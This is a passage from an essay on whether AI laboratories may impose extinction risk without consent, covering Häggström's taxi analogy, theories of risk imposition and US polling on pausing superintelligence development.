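The estimate is only a rough limit. Epoch measured the lag while the leaders were still advancing. If they stopped, open developers would have less to copy and might need more than four months to catch up, and even longer to surpass them. But the lag in a particular skill, such as hacking, can be much shorter than the average.

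A single company has less time than this, because its closest competitor may be only weeks behind. It could still announce a three-month halt in advance, invite the others to join, and resume if they refused. It might lose its lead, but by Epoch's estimate, open models would still be behind the frontier when it resumed. No laboratory has tried this, so Amodei's prediction that rivals would carry on is untested.

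## Who may accept the risk for everyone else

A laboratory could show that its gamble was a good one for most people and still have no right to take it. Reichstadter raised this objection outside Anthropic when he said the company was endangering his family. Olle Häggström, the Swedish mathematician who criticised Bostrom's model, has developed it into an argument about consent.

### A taxi at a rising bridge

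In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines the reader in a taxi with their two closest relatives. A bridge ahead has begun to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. The driver at least asks the passengers, whereas Sam Altman has asked hardly any of the eight billion people whose lives he may risk when he releases a new model.

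Five minutes is a trivial benefit, and the laboratories promise much more. Suppose instead that one passenger is having a heart attack and the hospital is across the bridge. She would probably tell the driver to jump, and she might be right. But her daughter and grandson are in the car too, and the driver ought to ask them as well. A larger benefit makes people more likely to accept the risk, but it doesn't entitle the driver to accept it on their behalf.

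Häggström accepts that everyday acts also endanger other people, as Decker stresses in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and he would ignore a chance of extinction as small as 10^-30. But a new model with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction would kill 8,000 people on average, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". He still does not say that such a risk is always wrong, because philosophers disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses.

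The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction from AI that a person would accept. He puts his own at 2 percent, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to one model at a time. If each release carried a separate 2 percent risk, humanity would probably be extinct after 35 releases. He also notes that Amodei has put the danger from AI at 10 to 25 percent, far above Aaronson's limit.

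Aaronson can accept a 2 percent risk of extinction only for himself. His neighbour might accept only a tenth of that, and a company cannot expose one of them to the risk without exposing the other.

### Why not everyone

Doctors need a patient's informed consent before a risky operation. Häggström considers extending this rule to AI and finds a problem that the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson described in 2006. If everyone affected by a large project had a veto, one person could stop it, and most of the technology that made the world richer would never have existed. Without a veto, some people face a risk they never accepted, and Hansson thinks it would be wrong to call that informed consent because they cannot opt out.

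In 2025, Häggström asked for "democratically legitimate collective consent". He wanted elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it. In his 2026 essay, he wrote that it was reasonable to ask for the consent of a "solid majority of the world's population". He suggested that requiring everyone's agreement might go too far, because it would amount to a blanket prohibition.

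A majority would be more than four billion people, and no existing institution could hold the vote. Pollsters could estimate the result fairly cheaply by interviewing a sample in each country, which makes the demand more practical. Even so, billions of people might be outvoted. Democracies let majorities set taxes, but they don't usually let a majority vote to test a dangerous drug on everyone else. People who lose an election can also try to reverse the result at the next one, which they could not do after extinction, and that is a reason to require much more than 51 percent. Häggström doesn't say how large a "solid" majority must be, or who should speak for children, who have the most years to lose.

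### When people may endanger others

Hansson has also proposed that people may impose a risk without everyone's permission if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of each person exposed. For example, a pedestrian faces some danger from other people's cars, but she also benefits from deliveries, buses and ambulances, and she may drive a car herself.

AI would pass this test more easily if its benefits reached everyone. Amodei himself worries that they may not reach the poorest countries. A farmer in Malawi could face the same risk of dying in an extinction as an Anthropic shareholder and receive far less in return. Sharing the cures fairly would weaken this objection, but the farmer would still have had no say in the rules.

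Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, ask whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind an action. They compare individuals' complaints rather than simply adding up benefits, so slightly better lives for billions could not justify killing one person. Some compare people's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed. They would allow a vaccine that exposes each child to a small risk but protects them from a larger one. Others give more weight to the complaint of the child whom the vaccine eventually kills.

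This way of thinking does not always favour a pause. Suppose a launch today carries a 20 percent risk of extinction, a launch in ten years carries 10 percent, and either would bring the cures at once if it went well. For a 20-year-old with a 99 percent chance of living through the decade, waiting would raise the chance of receiving the cures from 80 to 89 percent. For an 85-year-old with a 25 percent chance of living that long, waiting would lower it from 80 to about 23 percent. If we compare only their prospects, the 85-year-old has a much stronger complaint against waiting than the 20-year-old has against launching today.

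Pause advocates can reply that his complaint is of a different kind, because he wants others to accept a danger so that he can be saved. A man dying of kidney failure has far more to gain from a stranger's spare kidney than the stranger has to lose, but he may not take it without permission. I think this is the best defence of the argument from consent, and it works even if the benefits are huge.

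Companies often compensate the people they harm, and can at least pay the families of those they kill. Aguirre's liability rules could work well after a cyberattack. After extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation, so the threat of a lawsuit would add nothing to the developers' own fear of dying.

Compensation makes a risk acceptable only if people are free to turn it down, just as taking someone's car without their consent is theft even if you leave a fair price for it. This would still be true if a laboratory offered the compensation in advance, as it might say it does with the cures.

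### Asking the public

The demand for consent became part of a public campaign in October 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that developers can do it safely. Both conditions must hold, so a popular but unsafe project would still be banned. The institute does not define "strong". More than 71,000 people have signed, and Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists the AI pioneer Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon among the first signatories.

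Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes Aguirre as saying that no developer had asked humanity whether this was acceptable. "We did – and they think it's unacceptable," he added. In fact, the Future of Life Institute had polled 2,000 American adults for *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Of these, 64 percent said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or ever, and only 5 percent wanted it as quickly as possible. Tegmark concluded that 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", but this counts everyone who gave a less definite answer as an opponent of the race.

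The institute has an interest in the result, so it helps that other pollsters have found similar worries, but they asked different questions. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a question about speed, and respondents might have been thinking of jobs or data centres. The survey in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) is more relevant because its question was about companies building superintelligence. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covers a poll question about extinction, while the question in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) was about who should make the rules.

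| Source | People asked | Subject of the question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, 29 September to 5 October 2025 | An "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64 percent in favour |
| Mousicos | 1,000 registered US voters, late September 2026 | Companies building AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything | 58 percent opposed |
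| Labow | 2,140 US adults, 24 to 28 September 2026 | The speed of AI development in the United States | 64 percent too fast, 8 percent too slow |
| The Pulse of NH | 2,545 US adults, 9 to 13 October 2026; some questions went to half of them | The risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33 percent say it is high |
| Atlanta Journal-Constitution | 1,000 likely voters in Georgia, 7 to 15 October 2026 | More government regulation, or companies regulating themselves | Nearly 70 percent want more from government |

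Public opinion does not seem to have changed much. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reports that 63 percent of 1,118 Americans already said in September 2023 that regulation should actively prevent superintelligence.

People sound less willing to stop AI when they consider what they might lose. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports on a survey of 2,051 American adults in mid-September 2026. Most thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China and that AI could lead to medical breakthroughs. Respondents preferred slowing AI down to stopping it completely, which very few wanted. This is compatible with the 64 percent support for a pause, since a person can support a temporary halt to the most advanced systems and still want AI. The institute had also asked its respondents about benefits. To learn how much a mention of cures changes people's minds, pollsters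 would have to mention them to only a random half of their sample.

Mentioning a rival does not always make people want to race. TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* describes a 2024 poll of 1,040 Americans in which 75 percent of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a "careful controlled approach" to being the first country with extremely powerful AI. The question was rather one-sided, because it described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries. But the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that in the 2026 poll Labow describes, about eight in ten adults thought it highly important to keep AI under human control, and fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

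These polls are good evidence that Americans have not agreed to the laboratories' plans, but weaker evidence of what people would accept if they understood the choice. No respondent had to weigh, say, a 10 percent chance of extinction against a good chance of curing a parent's dementia.

### Patients and the old

Häggström wants a majority to approve the building of superintelligence, but patients who would die of cancer during a pause have not agreed to go without it. Pause advocates can answer that a company launches a superintelligence but does not give people cancer. However, a government that bans the work is also using force, as Barnett's surgeon example suggests, so a compulsory pause needs public support too. Polls suggest that in the United States this support would be easier to get than support for a race.

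Like PauseAI, Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader who signed the institute's statement, would offer these patients AI tools that help to cure diseases.

Bostrom's model suggests another reply, that the old and the ill have reason to accept more risk than the young. Surveys give this only mixed support. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports that 91 percent of Baby Boomers wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower, compared with 74 percent of Generation Z and 63 percent of Millennials. In the 2026 polls, however, young people were more worried, and 65 percent of people under 30 thought AI was bad for society, compared with 53 percent of those aged 40 and over. None of these questions mentioned longer lives, so the answers cannot show how much risk old people would accept to live longer.

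Häggström objects to the idea that people would want an early launch if they understood their own interests. He calls this a kind of paternalism, and says he does not favour the kind that offers very long lives at a 95 percent risk of killing everyone. But some old people surely would take a large risk knowingly. A dying woman may try an experimental drug because it endangers only her, whereas superintelligence would put her grandchildren at risk too.

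### Whether governments can consent for us

Protesters have no more right than Amodei to decide for everyone, and most pause advocates think elected governments should do it. Häggström wants strict regulation in the United States, followed by binding international agreements, and he doubts that China's leaders are any keener than America's to destroy the world. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) points to one way Congress could make the decision.

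Pause advocates disagree with the laboratories about what should happen until governments act. The laboratories are still building AI, and Häggström thinks they should have to show that the risk is small before they continue. He also thinks that "someone else will do it" explains their behaviour but doesn't excuse it.

Americans elected Donald Trump, who opposes a slowdown, but it is hard to treat his election as consent to a risk of extinction. Only 31 percent of adults approved of his handling of AI in September 2026. That month, *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported that voters in both parties wanted the public, rather than Silicon Valley billionaires, to decide AI's future. Yet the 1,502 voters surveyed ranked AI last of 13 issues they cared about. This is a problem for pause advocates too, since politicians can safely ignore a majority that votes on other issues.

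Governments have also taken such risks without asking the public. Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought it very unlikely, but they still called further work on the question "highly desirable" in their report. The United States had an elected government, but it went ahead in secret, so the public did not know about the danger and could not object.

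An open vote in Congress would be much better than that, but Americans are only about 4 percent of the world's people. Even if China joined the decision, the two governments would represent about a fifth of humanity, and Chinese citizens could not vote their government out.
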